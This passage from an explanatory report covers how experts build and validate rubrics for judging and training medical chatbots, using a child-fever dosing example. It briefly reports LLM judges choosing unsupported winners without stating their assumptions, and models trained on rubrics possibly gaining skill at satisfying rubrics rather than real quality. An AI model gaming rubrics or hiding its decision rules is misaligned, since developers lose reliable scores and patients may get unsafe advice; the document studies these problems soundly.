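Voting on criteria accepts far more of the good replies, but also more of the bad ones, which matters if a bad reply could hurt a child. List also describes cases in which the overall vote is more accurate. Engineers might sense that a space shuttle is unsafe but disagree about which part is faulty, so no single part gets a majority against it. Similarly, most of the physicians could worry about a reply but each think it fails a different criterion.

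The two procedures could conflict often. For two criteria and a large group, List calculates a conflict rate of 25% if every combination of individual opinions is equally likely, and 12.5% under another assumption. Conflict becomes more likely with more criteria. If physicians judged each criterion met 77% of the time, as HealthBench's did, and all their judgments were independent, the two procedures would nearly always conflict for a large panel once a reply had to meet three criteria. The true rate is probably much lower because real judgments are not independent. A physician who dislikes a reply will often fail it on several criteria.

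Most rubrics are already premise-based, because a judge decides each criterion and a formula then computes the score. The formula is usually a weighted sum rather than a rule that an output must meet both criteria, so the verdict depends on weights that the experts may disagree about.

### When a rubric does not pick a winner

A trade-off rule states which output wins when one is better on some criteria and worse on others. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, show what happens without one. Two chatbots answer the question "How can I get to campus?" Answer A says that walking is free and the bus is faster for longer trips. Answer B recommends one option. The rubric has four criteria but no weights, so many weightings are compatible with it, including these two:

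| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. Even if everyone agrees on all eight verdicts, the better answer depends on the weighting.

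Pan and colleagues call the weightings that a rubric permits its admissible weights. These are never negative and add up to 1, and the people who write the rubric can add limits, such as "safety counts for at least a quarter". For each admissible weighting, the score difference is:

difference = sum of weight × (A's verdict − B's verdict)

The smallest and largest differences form an interval. The rubric supports A if the whole interval is above zero, B if it is all below zero, and neither otherwise. In the travel example, the interval runs from −0.40 to +0.40 across weightings between the two in the table, so the rubric supports neither.

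The same test applies to the first fever rubric, under which Answer A beat Answer B by 20 points to 17 despite ignoring the child's weight. Both answers earned the 7 points for asking about the medicine, which leaves 23 points to divide. B earns whatever the weight criterion is worth, and A earns the rest. If the physicians agree only that the weight criterion deserves between 8 and 14 points, the result ranges from A winning by 7 points to B winning by 5, and the rubric supports neither answer. If they agree that it deserves at least 12, B wins, and they don't have to settle on an exact number.

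### What judges do with a conflict

Language models acting as judges often pick a winner even when the criteria conflict. Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as adding numbers or converting units, with five yes-or-no criteria. In the main experiment, the judge received a list showing which answer was better on each criterion, so it did not have to read the answers. It was told to declare a winner only if that answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, which is known as the strict Pareto rule. If each answer was better on something, the judge had to reply that the comparison was undetermined. The judge was also told not to invent weights or count criteria.

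Six open-weight models, run without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged every pair with a clear winner or an exact tie. On the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, five of the models picked an unsupported winner 9% to 26% of the time, and GLM-4-9B did so 81% of the time. Many choices changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. In all 577 cases where a model chose the same answer in both orders, that answer was better on more criteria, so the models had in effect used the majority rule that the instructions banned.

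Reasoning nearly eliminated the problem when the rule was explicit and the models received the criterion results. Three models with reasoning on made 2 errors in 9,720 judgments of conflicts. When judges had to read the answers themselves, the stronger GPT-6.1-sol made no errors on 400 presentations of conflicting answers, while Qwen3-8B wrongly picked a winner in 84.

Without a stated trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 176 of the same 400 presentations. In 119 of those cases (29.8% of all presentations), it did not mention the assumption it had used. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction, because the researchers also changed the output format. Picking a winner was not clearly a mistake either, since the model had not been told how to handle a conflict. But a developer who sees only the verdict would not know that the model had resolved a trade-off the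 experts had left open.

### Whose verdict on each criterion

People who agree on a trade-off rule can still reach different verdicts with it. Pan and colleagues tested this with MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare the same two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and then choose an overall winner. They applied the strict Pareto rule to each person's own criterion scores, and its winner differed from that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%). When they replaced the person's scores with the average of the other three people's, the rule's winner differed from the person's choice in 780 comparisons (28.8%).

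Averaging did not cause the increase, because disagreement rose about as much when one other person's scores replaced the average. The raters evidently judged the same answers differently on the criteria. The 0.6% may understate disagreement, though, because people who have already decided which answer they prefer may adjust their criterion scores to fit. Even so, the panel cannot expect a shared rubric to reproduce each physician's verdicts, however carefully it chooses the weights.

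### Comparing the trade-off rules

The dispute over the child's weight is a good test for trade-off rules. Suppose two replies are equally good except in when they give a dose. The dose-first reply gives a usable range at once, and the weight-first reply gives no dose until the parent supplies the weight. Each of the nine panellists divides 10 points between "gives a dose the parent can use now" and "gives no dose before knowing the weight". Four give 8 points to the first criterion and 2 to the second, four do the opposite, and one gives 5 to each.

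| Rule | Which reply wins | What the panel gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Neither | Any difference in importance |
| Average of the panellists' weights | Neither | The fact that eight of the nine have a clear preference |
| Veto on any dose before the weight | Weight-first | The advice-line doctors' standard |
| More say for experts who do well on factual tests | Depends on who does well | An equal say on values |
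| A separate rubric for each school | Each wins under one rubric | A single score |
| Sending the case to a person | Depends on the person | Speed and low cost |

Weighting criteria equally is still a choice. It favours whichever answer meets more criteria, so anyone who splits a criterion in two doubles its influence. The evidence on whether other weights work better is mixed. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) used a language model to judge which criterion in each pair mattered more, and the resulting weights predicted preferences up to 5.79% more accurately than equal weights. The paper acknowledges that such a model may not know enough to weigh criteria in healthcare. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and found no consistent benefit from changing the weighting or grouping.

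These results fit Dawes's finding that exact weights matter little on average. But the weights can still decide the outcome in a few cases, as they do for the two fever replies.

Averaging the panellists' weights has the same faults as averaging their verdicts, though it looks fairer, because it hides the disagreement and the result depends on who is on the panel. Replacing the neutral panellist with another doctor who wants a dose at once would make the averages 5.3 and 4.7, and the dose-first reply would win every such comparison.

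Experts may also assign weights badly. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 expert-written rubrics in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*. In 10 of the 48 they could score, the weights tended to be higher for criteria that a simulated panel considered less essential. A language model played all five experts on that panel, so some of the apparent mistakes may be the model's.

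### Vetoes for safety

If a criterion is a veto, an answer can't make up for failing it by doing well on the others. Aich and colleagues calculated that when scores are summed, an answer that fails one core criterion and meets all the others can keep 95% of its score on average. This is a worst case, because they used the core criterion with the smallest weight in each rubric, but it shows how little a serious failure can lower the total.

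Developers have built vetoes of different strengths. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an output receives no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, applies a penalty score to only one part of the rubric when the agent breaks a strict rule. *DeliverBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional projects, gives its "fatal-gate" criteria no weight and checks them separately. This design suits measurement well because a reader can see both how good the work is and whether it has a disqualifying fault.

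Raising a criterion's weight may not be enough. In the training experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the model scored about 25 on separate physician-written criteria when the weights were changed, compared with 26 for the ordinary sum. The score rose to 35 when the same criteria were grouped and a group earned credit only if the answer met every criterion in it. A grouped rubric that allowed partial credit did about as well, so the experiment is better evidence for judging related criteria together than for absolute vetoes.

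Vetoes also magnify the judge's mistakes. If a judge has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound answer on each of five veto criteria, about 23% of sound answers will get zero. A panel should keep the list of vetoes short and use it only for failures that nearly everyone considers unacceptable. All nine fever panellists would presumably veto a dose that is dangerous for any two-year-old, but they would not agree to veto every dose given before the parent supplies the weight. The advice-line doctors could just as reasonably demand a veto on replies without a dose, and with both vetoes every reply would get zero.

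### Giving more weight to accurate experts

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more influence to experts who prove accurate. The organisers mix the questions they need answered with calibration questions from the same field, whose answers they already know. In *Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*, experts gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. The true value should fall below an expert's 5th percentile about one time in 20, and above the 95th just as often. In *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane explain that the method combines this calibration score with an information score, which rewards narrower ranges, and turns the result into weights. They warn that the method is demanding to run.

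Testing experts seems worthwhile. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions beat weighting them equally in all but one of the 33 studies. That comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weighting. Testing on new questions is rarely possible, because organisers consult experts about quantities that nobody has measured.

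The fever panel could use calibration questions about facts that bear on its dispute, such as how many parents can give their child's weight to within a kilogram, provided that somebody has measured this. Experts who answer well deserve more influence over similar factual estimates. But no measurement can settle whether a possible overdose is worse than a delay in treatment, so experts can't be scored on that question. A pharmacist who knows exactly how children absorb paracetamol has no special authority over how much risk a family should accept. Performance weights would give experts who estimate facts well more influence over value judgments too, and the precise numbers would make this hard to notice.

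### Agreeing on ranges and sending the rest to people

A panel that cannot agree on exact weights may still agree on a range for each weight. Pan and colleagues tested this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI systems on four criteria and chose an overall winner. The strict Pareto rule decided 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons and disagreed with the person's overall choice in 0.9% of those that could be checked. The researchers then let each criterion count for between 20% and 40% of the total. A system that won three criteria and lost one then won overall, because the three criteria together carried at least 60% of the weight. This raised the share of decided comparisons to 80.5%, but the rule disagreed with people's overall choices in 3.9% of the newly decided cases.

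Another set of limits let safety carry up to 55% of the weight. A system that won on three other criteria was then no longer guaranteed to beat one that was better on safety, so the rule left such cases undecided, which is milder than a veto. This rule made 14 fewer errors than the 20–40% rule, a small gain, and decided slightly fewer comparisons.

Experts who find it hard to state limits can compare examples instead. If the emergency physician prefers Answer A to Answer B, the weight criterion cannot be worth more to her than the three criteria that only A meets combined. Pan and colleagues tried this with 80 MultiPref raters, using at most four comparisons from each. For 78 of them, at least one weighting fitted all their choices. The narrower limits settled 110 more comparisons, but the result disagreed with the rater in 16 (about 15%) of the 106 that had a clear overall winner. The decisions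 this method adds therefore still need checking.

The undecided cases are good candidates for human review. When Pan and colleagues applied equal weights to HUMAINE and picked a winner whenever either system was ahead, the 20–40% limits did not support 8.3% of the decisions, and those decisions contained 54% of the errors. A statistical model trained to predict errors found them at least as well, but it needs past verdicts for training, while the limits need only the criterion scores. The study counted the errors a reviewer would see but did not measure how many the reviewer would correct.

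Voting theory leads to a similar policy. List (2012) explains in *Judgment aggregation* that a panel can avoid contradictions like the one in the opening example by accepting a statement only if more than two thirds of its members support it. With three panellists this requires unanimity, so both criteria and the overall verdict would remain undecided. List warns that small minorities can then block decisions. For a rubric, this is tolerable if few cases are blocked and a physician is available to read them. The physician also needs a standard, because otherwise the verdict will depend on whether an advice-line doctor or a family doctor reviews the case.

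### Keeping the minority's standard

Before choosing between the two positions, the fever panel should look for a reply that reduces the conflict. A short table of doses by weight would let the parent act at once and still match the dose to the child's weight. It would fail the criterion as worded, "gives no dose until the parent has supplied the child's weight", but might meet the concern behind it. The family doctor may accept the table or object that parents will guess the weight. The panel would learn more from either response than from another round of ratings.

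If the dispute remains, the panel can keep the agreed criteria in a common rubric and write two short supplements, one for each school. A judge then gives every reply a dose-first score and a weight-first score. Suppose one chatbot scores 0.72 dose-first and 0.64 weight-first, and another scores 0.66 and 0.60. The first is better by both standards, so a clinic choosing between them doesn't need to settle the dispute. If the second chatbot scored 0.70 weight-first instead, the clinic would have to choose a standard, and an averaged score would have hidden that choice.

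A chatbot can follow only one standard when it replies to a parent, so the organisation responsible for it should choose that standard openly, with the physicians' advice. The organisation may have good reasons to choose differently in different settings. If nurses can ring the parent back within minutes, the chatbot can wait for the weight. There may be a stronger case for giving a range at once in an app that parents use alone at night.

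The losing side's criterion and reasons should stay on file with the rubric, along with the facts that might change the decision. If the organisation chooses dose-first replies and later finds that parents often give the top of the range to small children, it can return to the standard the family doctors already wrote. Separate versions of the rubric multiply quickly, since three independent two-sided disputes would produce eight. The panel should therefore use separate versions only for disputes in which the same people consistently take the same side and the choice changes which replies win.

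## A complete procedure and what it costs

So far, the fever rubric has gone through interviews, revision and panels with no limit on the experts' time. Surgeons have estimated how long a full procedure for developing grading criteria takes. They face a similar problem because training programmes increasingly want to judge how well trainees operate instead of counting their operations. In July 2026, a European surgical society (EAES) and an American one (SAGES) released a shared plan for building the grading forms, described in *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (Campioni-Norman, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). The plan is the clearest documented case of combining CTA and Delphi in a single procedure.

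### The surgeons' plan

| Stage | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Review existing forms, then define what the scores are for and what a barely competent surgeon can do | Two reviewers and a steering committee of 6–10 | 3–4 months |
| Break the operation into steps while watching videos | 2–4 expert surgeons | 1 month |
| CTA interviews | Usually more than 15 experts | 3–6 months |
| Thematic analysis, which sorts the answers into a list of steps and their variations | Two researchers | 1 month |
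| Delphi panel | The experts from the interviews | 3 months |
| Questionnaire on importance and difficulty | A much wider group, nearly 200 in one earlier project | 3 months |
| Draft the form | Steering committee | 1 month |
| Pilot | 5–7 people, some of them new to the project | 1 month |
| Rater training and validation | Depends on the form | Not stated |

If the stages run one after another, these times add up to 16 to 20 months before anyone trains a rater or validates the form.

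The interviewers work through the early breakdown with each expert. For example, one step in setting up a keyhole operation is inserting the ports that the instruments pass through. The breakdown records how to do this (straight in, with the tips in view) and the intended result (no injury to anything nearby). The interviewer then asks the expert what good and bad performance of the step look like, which errors they have made or seen, and which step matters most for the patient.

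In the Delphi rounds, the experts rate each step as mandatory, optional or prohibited, and Campioni-Norman and colleagues suggest requiring 70% agreement. The "optional" rating suits surgery, where competent people do some things differently. On the fever panel, seven of the nine members would have to agree, so this rule would not resolve the even split over withholding a dose until the parent gives the child's weight. The steering committee decides anything still unresolved, so a few people could end up deciding the most contested criterion.

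The questionnaire then determines which of the agreed steps are worth grading. Experts score each step for importance and difficulty, and each error for its effect on patients. Selecting steps by difficulty makes sense for an exam, but difficulty alone could rule out easy criteria that matter for safety, such as the one against aspirin. The scores for patient harm should keep those criteria in.

In the pilot, people grade a video while thinking aloud, which shows why their scores differ. The group includes future graders, future candidates, and surgeons who did not help write the form.

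A taskforce agreed on the plan at a two-day meeting in London in May 2025, after each society had presented its own method. Nobody has tested the plan against a shorter one. Where the methods differed, the taskforce often kept both versions. For example, the European society had used a Delphi panel but not the questionnaire, and the American society had done the reverse. The shared plan includes both, which together take six months. Each society had already built forms without one of these stages, so a team that is short of time can probably skip one too.

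The societies will first try the plan on a form for keyhole hernia repair. Campioni-Norman and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may require more time and expertise than some institutions have. They designed it for grading surgeons and hope that AI will eventually do some of the grading, but it offers no direct evidence about grading a chatbot's answers.

### Faster methods in AI

Developers of AI benchmarks work much faster, because several new models would come out while a team spent 16 months on a rubric for chatbots. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots ask patients the right questions, with more than 60,000 criteria for 5,200 invented cases. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) has 3,130 criteria for 282 real questions from a pancreatic cancer charity's helpline. *Xpertbench* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company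 ByteDance, has 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, finance and education.

| | First draft | Who decides | Main stages left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Language models, using clinical guidelines | Three experts vote to keep or delete each criterion, and two votes keep it | Interviews, experts' own lists, a second round |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two oncology fellows (doctors training as cancer specialists) separately, after which a model merges their lists | A third fellow | Interviews, discussion, a panel |
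| *Xpertbench* | A language model, using the task and an expert's reference answer | One expert rewrites and weights the criteria, and at least one more reviews them | Interviews, experts' own lists, a panel |

None of the three projects interviewed experts about real cases, so they probably missed much of the tacit knowledge CTA is meant to find. Starting from a model's draft makes this omission worse. Gong and colleagues' experts could suggest better wording, but the paper describes no step for adding a criterion the models had missed. ByteDance's experts could rewrite anything, but a long list of plausible criteria may have made them less likely to notice missing ones.

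Chen and colleagues report that model-written rubrics tend to favour format and length and to neglect unstated requirements, such as whether a plan is feasible or safe. In a test on 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, replacing these rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The gain would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guidelines as their fellows, along with a similar set of sample answers, and had it write its own rubrics. Models scored 17.9 points higher on GPT-5's rubrics, but 18 of the 22 moved by at most one place in the ranking. GPT-5's criteria were evidently easier to meet, which matters a great deal when deciding whether a chatbot is good enough to use, but little when choosing between chatbots.

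With a very small panel, the result also depends on who happens to be on it. Suppose 70% of all specialists would keep a certain criterion. A majority vote of three randomly chosen specialists would still delete it 22% of the time. If only 40% would keep it, it would survive 35% of the time. A second round would let an outvoted expert explain a good reason for keeping a criterion. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, one fellow gave 10 points for mentioning radiation and another gave 2. The merged list showed both numbers, but the third fellow had to set the final value alone.

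ByteDance avoided many disputes by dropping tasks whose grading depended on subjective preference. This makes the benchmark more objective, but it might have excluded the fever question, even though parents will still ask it.

Even these shortcuts take a lot of expert time at scale. Three votes on each of 60,000 criteria come to 180,000 votes, or 1,000 hours at 20 seconds each. ByteDance needed experts to grade sample answers to guide its judge, which took so much work that the main results cover only 245 of the tasks.

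Zhao and colleagues also found unclear criteria in a cheap way that any team could copy. Two models graded the same answers with the same rubric, and if their totals differed by more than 20 points out of 100, another model reworded the rubric. One criterion only stated that nobody has shown high doses of vitamin C to help patients with any cancer. One grader gave an answer no points because it did not say this, while the other gave it full points because it did not recommend vitamin C. The reworded criterion began "The response should explicitly state that".

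### What to keep with only six weeks

No study has compared short procedures with long ones, so any advice on what to cut is a judgment based on cases like these. Interviews are probably the most important stage to keep, because later stages mostly sort and test what the experts have already said.

Zupanc, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues (2015), in *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques*, offer some evidence that cutting interviews loses more than cutting review. They had 20 specialists think aloud while performing colonoscopies, then interviewed nine of them using video of the procedure. Six experts then reviewed the resulting list of skills, in place of a Delphi panel. An early draft from the first ten specialists changed substantially once the researchers had analysed all 20. The six reviewers changed much less, adding two items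 and reorganising a few others, though they may have been reluctant to criticise a nearly finished list. The changes after the first ten specialists also mean that a team with time for only six interviews will miss things, and should choose people with different jobs.

For the fever rubric, a six-week version might look like this:

| Week | Work | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three experts help to write one page on what the score is for and what the worst acceptable answer looks like | 3 |
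| 2–3 | Interview six physicians for 90 minutes each, draft criteria, and have each physician spend an hour checking the wording | 15 |
| 4 | Nine panellists rate the criteria privately, meet to discuss the disputed ones, and rate them again | 27 |
| 5 | Five newcomers grade sample answers while thinking aloud | 10 |
| 6 | Five other experts review the finished rubric | 5 |

The total is 60 hours, or $9,000 at an assumed rate of $150 an hour, not counting analysts' time. The plan omits the wide questionnaire and replaces the literature review with a quick search for existing rubrics. One analyst does the thematic analysis, perhaps with a language model's help, and the physicians check the wording to guard against misreadings.

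This is practical for a core set of criteria that apply to many prompts, but not for thousands of prompts that each need their own list. For criteria specific to one prompt, Zhao and colleagues' method is a reasonable choice, with two changes. The two experts should write their lists before they see any model's answers, unlike the fellows in Zhao and colleagues' study. When the lists conflict over values, the third expert should send the conflict to the panel.

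### Checking that the rubric measures the right thing

Experts can agree closely on a rubric that measures the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which applies ideas from psychological testing to language-model benchmarks, defines construct validity as whether a test measures what its makers want it to. A team needs evidence of construct validity as well as agreement.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a nine-item form for grading AI summaries of patients' medical notes. Seven physicians trained on shared examples, then completed 779 gradings at about ten minutes each, or about 130 hours in total. The paper reports a reliability of 0.867 for the average of several raters. Working backwards from this figure with the Spearman-Brown formula for five raters gives about 0.57 for a single physician, close to the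 paper's Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575.

**A second panel.** Experts who did not write the rubric can vote on whether each criterion is essential. Aich and colleagues summarise such votes with a measure from 1975:

content validity ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) ÷ half the panel

With five panellists, four "essential" votes give a score of 0.6 and two give −0.2. Votes cannot reveal a missing criterion, so the panel should write its own short list before reading the rubric. The organisers can also add a few decoy criteria, as Aich and colleagues did with their simulated experts. Decoys for the fever rubric might include "advises holding a burn under running water" and "is well organised". If the panel calls the decoys essential, its approval of the real criteria is weak evidence that they are essential.

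A language model is a poor substitute for this panel. Aich and colleagues planted defects in expert-written rubrics and asked a model to name the defect in each, or to answer "none". It answered correctly for 57% of 540 rubrics, and answered "none" for only 18% of the sound ones.

**Known good and bad answers.** A rubric should score good answers higher than bad ones, but passing this test can be weak evidence that the rubric works. For the form that grades medical summaries, the good examples came from GPT-4o with careful instructions, and the bad ones came from smaller models told to make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues checked that larger models scored at least as well as smaller ones from the same family. In both cases, the two groups of answers differed in many ways. A rubric that rewarded only length might pass the second check if larger models write longer answers.

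*Validation of educational assessments* makes the same objection to comparing experienced doctors with students, a method used in 73% of studies of simulation-based assessment. If a test of stitching actually measured only sterile technique, senior doctors would still outscore students, because they are better at both.

It is more informative to take one good reply and change one thing at a time:

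| Change | What should happen to the score |
|---|---|
| Delete the warning signs | It loses the points for warning signs and no others |
| Move the warning signs below a long passage on home care | It loses the same points |
| Multiply the dose per kilogram by ten | The reply fails outright |
| Reword every sentence but keep the advice | It stays the same |
| Add 2,000 words of accurate but irrelevant detail | It does not rise |

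The physicians' first draft would fail this test badly. It gives 10 points for tying the dose to the child's weight, but no criterion requires the dose to be correct, so a reply with ten times the safe dose could earn all 30 points. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of their 22 models, at 82.3%, yet made factual errors more often than OpenAI's other models. They discovered this because they had checked facts separately, splitting each answer into single claims and counting an error only if two models with web search both judged the claim wrong.

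A rubric probably captures something real if people who have never seen it prefer the answers it scores highly. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tested this with four language models, which judged how supportive a chatbot had been in 50 conversations without seeing the rubric. Their average judgment correlated with the rubric's score at 0.748. Language models may share preferences, so human raters would be more convincing.

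Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a model that chose between pairs of answers without a rubric. It agreed with the rubric only 38% to 59% of the time, which they took to mean that the rubric captures more detail. That may be true, but if high agreement shows that a rubric is valid and low agreement shows that it adds information, no result could count against the rubric. A team should decide beforehand what level of agreement would worry it, and have an expert read the answers where the model and the rubric disagree.

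The most convincing check is whether higher scores go with better outcomes for the people the work is meant to help. *Supporting laparoscopic general surgery training with digital technology* describes a study in which at least ten peers rated a video from each of 20 weight-loss surgeons. Patients of higher-scoring surgeons had fewer complications and deaths, after adjustment for risk. *Assessment methods in laparoscopic colorectal surgery* reports a link between scores and patients' outcomes for a rectal surgery form that researchers had developed with Delphi. These are associations, and the higher-scoring surgeons may also have had better teams, but they are much stronger evidence than a comparison of seniors' scores with students'.

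A total score can predict outcomes even if some of its parts do not. In *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, patients of surgeons with higher overall skill had shorter hospital stays and fewer readmissions, but skill at some individual steps had no apparent link with certain outcomes. A team should therefore test criteria separately as well as together. It should not automatically delete criteria with no apparent link, since they may affect an outcome that nobody measured.

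AI researchers can sometimes use success at a task as the outcome. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well AI agents personalise their work, found that models with higher rubric scores also succeeded more often. But a generally stronger model would do better on both measures, so comparing models has the same weakness as comparing seniors with students. Comparing several answers from one model would be a fairer test.

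For the fever rubric, the team could give parents high-scoring and low-scoring replies, then ask them to measure out the dose in coloured water and say what would make them call a doctor. If parents do no better with the high-scoring replies, the rubric needs work, however many experts approved it. A hundred parents could reveal a large difference in how accurately they measure the dose, but would be far too few to show whether children with serious infections reach a doctor sooner, because at a rate of 1 in 200 the group would probably include at most one such child.

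## Turning the criteria into a judge and a reward signal

Once a rubric becomes a training target, the model learns from the judge's verdicts, and the physicians influence it only through the criteria they wrote. Suppose the model writes four replies to the parent's message, and a judge grades them against the first draft of the fever rubric. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each score with the others:

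advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

| Reply | Points out of 30 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A: meets every criterion except the one on the child's weight | 20 | +0.1 |
| B: meets only the criteria on the child's weight and the medicine | 17 | −0.3 |
| C: meets all five criteria | 30 | +1.5 |
| D: asks about the medicine and suggests fluids | 9 | −1.3 |

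The algorithm then makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Reply A ignores the child's weight, but it still becomes slightly more likely because it scored above the group's average of 19. A criterion that all four replies pass, such as "does not recommend aspirin", has no effect on the update because it raises every score equally, but it would have an effect if one of the replies failed it.

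### Fitting the experts' criteria to each question

A panel can agree on a core set of criteria, but it can't write a separate rubric for each of the thousands of questions in a training run. *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that divides this work between experts and language models. Practising physicians wrote 50 reusable medical criteria, such as "medication and dosage accuracy" and "safety-netting advice" (telling people when to get help). Doctoral students wrote 103 criteria for mathematics.

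Language models then adapt these criteria to each question. One model selects and weights the relevant criteria. Others analyse what the question requires, merge their proposals, check for overlaps and vague wording, and rewrite the result. For the fever message, they might turn "medication and dosage accuracy" into "bases the dose on the child's weight, or asks for the weight". This process adapted 50 criteria to 14,713 medical training questions.

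Each question's criteria keep the identifier of the source criterion they came from, so APTER can count related failures across questions. For example, a reply that never asks for a child's weight and one that never asks about an adult's kidney disease would both count against "proactive follow-up questions". When the model keeps failing at least 75% of the checks under one source criterion, APTER pauses ordinary training. It then trains the model on good answers that a stronger model wrote to correct that weakness, and resumes ordinary training afterward.

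Wang and colleagues trained three of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models' averages on four mathematics tests rose by 6.1 to 15.9 points, and their HealthBench scores rose by 15.4 to 18.0 points. Their scores on multiple-choice medical exams mostly changed little. Qwen3-8B, for example, gained 15.4 points on HealthBench but less than 0.1 on each of two exams. Only the newest model improved much, gaining 7.2 points on one of the exams.

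The training evidently taught Qwen3-8B to write fuller answers without adding much of the knowledge that exams test. That could still be a real improvement, because a parent needs the warning signs as well as a correct fact. But HealthBench, like the training, uses a rubric and a model as judge, so some of the gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics.

### Finding the fault when expert and judge disagree

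Between training runs, experts in the APTER procedure grade sample answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's. They first ask whether the criterion is sound, and only then whether the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues illustrate the possible results with four simple mathematics problems:

| Where the fault lies | Example | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | Adds $8 to a $60 price for an 8% tax | Confirms the judge's low score |
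| The judge | Fails a correct solution of 2(x − 3) = 10 for skipping an optional step | Changes the verdict and keeps the criterion |
| The rubric for this question | Accepts a few examples as proof of a claim about all whole numbers | Rewrites the rubric |
| The source criterion | Demands at least three calculation steps for a simple recipe problem | Rewrites the criterion for every later question |

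The emergency physician made similar distinctions when she compared her 20 verdicts with the judge's, and she reworded the criterion only where it was at fault. These distinctions matter more with a reusable framework, because one bad source criterion can spread to thousands of rubrics. If the physicians' criterion on safety-netting rewarded any list of signs, wherever it appeared, the models might repeat that mistake for every illness.

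The four problems only show how the sorting works. Wang and colleagues do not report how often each fault occurred. With those frequencies, a developer could decide whether to spend the experts' time on the judge or on the criteria. They also never trained a model without the sorting step, so the step's effect on the results is unknown.

### How much the experts contribute

Some of the other experiments come closer to measuring what the experts added. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with different rewards and otherwise similar settings:

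| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | HealthBench sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.3 | 23.3 | 55.9 | 45.4 |
| Correct final answer only | 89.2 | 37.8 | 58.7 | – |
| Five general criteria for every question | 87.6 | 39.3 | 57.8 | 47.8 |
| Other datasets' rubrics, written without the framework | 89.7 | 33.0 | 57.6 | 47.3 |
| Rubrics from the experts' framework, before the final edit | 86.9 | 36.7 | 56.1 | 48.2 |
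| Rubrics from the experts' framework, after the final edit | 90.9 | 41.6 | 59.0 | 50.5 |

The finished rubrics did best on every test, and beat the rubrics written without the framework by 3.3 points on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues credit the experts' framework. However, language models had also checked and rewritten these rubrics, and that edit alone added 2.4 points on HealthBench. Before the edit, the framework's rubrics were ahead on only two of the four tests. The competing rubrics came from other projects and did not go through the same edit.

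A fair test would edit both sets of rubrics in the same way, or compare the physicians' framework with one written by a model. Each result also comes from a single training run, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the whole system than for the experts' contribution to it.

Google Research has built a similar framework, RubricsTree, for judging advice based on people's own health data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a panel led by a physician reviewed 4,000 real questions and chose more than 100 yes-or-no criteria. A model selects the relevant ones for each question. When six other experts graded the same answers, RubricsTree's verdicts agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an existing method that applies broad principles. This is strong evidence for specific criteria, but again it doesn't show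 how much of the improvement came from the experts' knowledge and how much from the format of the criteria.

Direct comparisons of expert-written and model-written criteria have had mixed results. In Gunjal and colleagues' *Rubrics as Rewards*, the two worked about equally well when the model writing the rubric had a reference answer, but in a later test the criteria written by people worked better.

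Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a small Qwen model on the same questions with rubrics from people or from OpenAI's o3-mini. The human-written rubrics did better on seven of nine measures. The table shows three of those seven and, in the last row, one of the two on which they did slightly worse:

| Measure | Before training | Model-written rubrics | Human-written rubrics |
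|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general questions | 55.4 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Rubric score, specialist science questions | 33.6 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| AlpacaEval, share of comparisons won | 30.0 | 39.5 | 46.4 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.0 |

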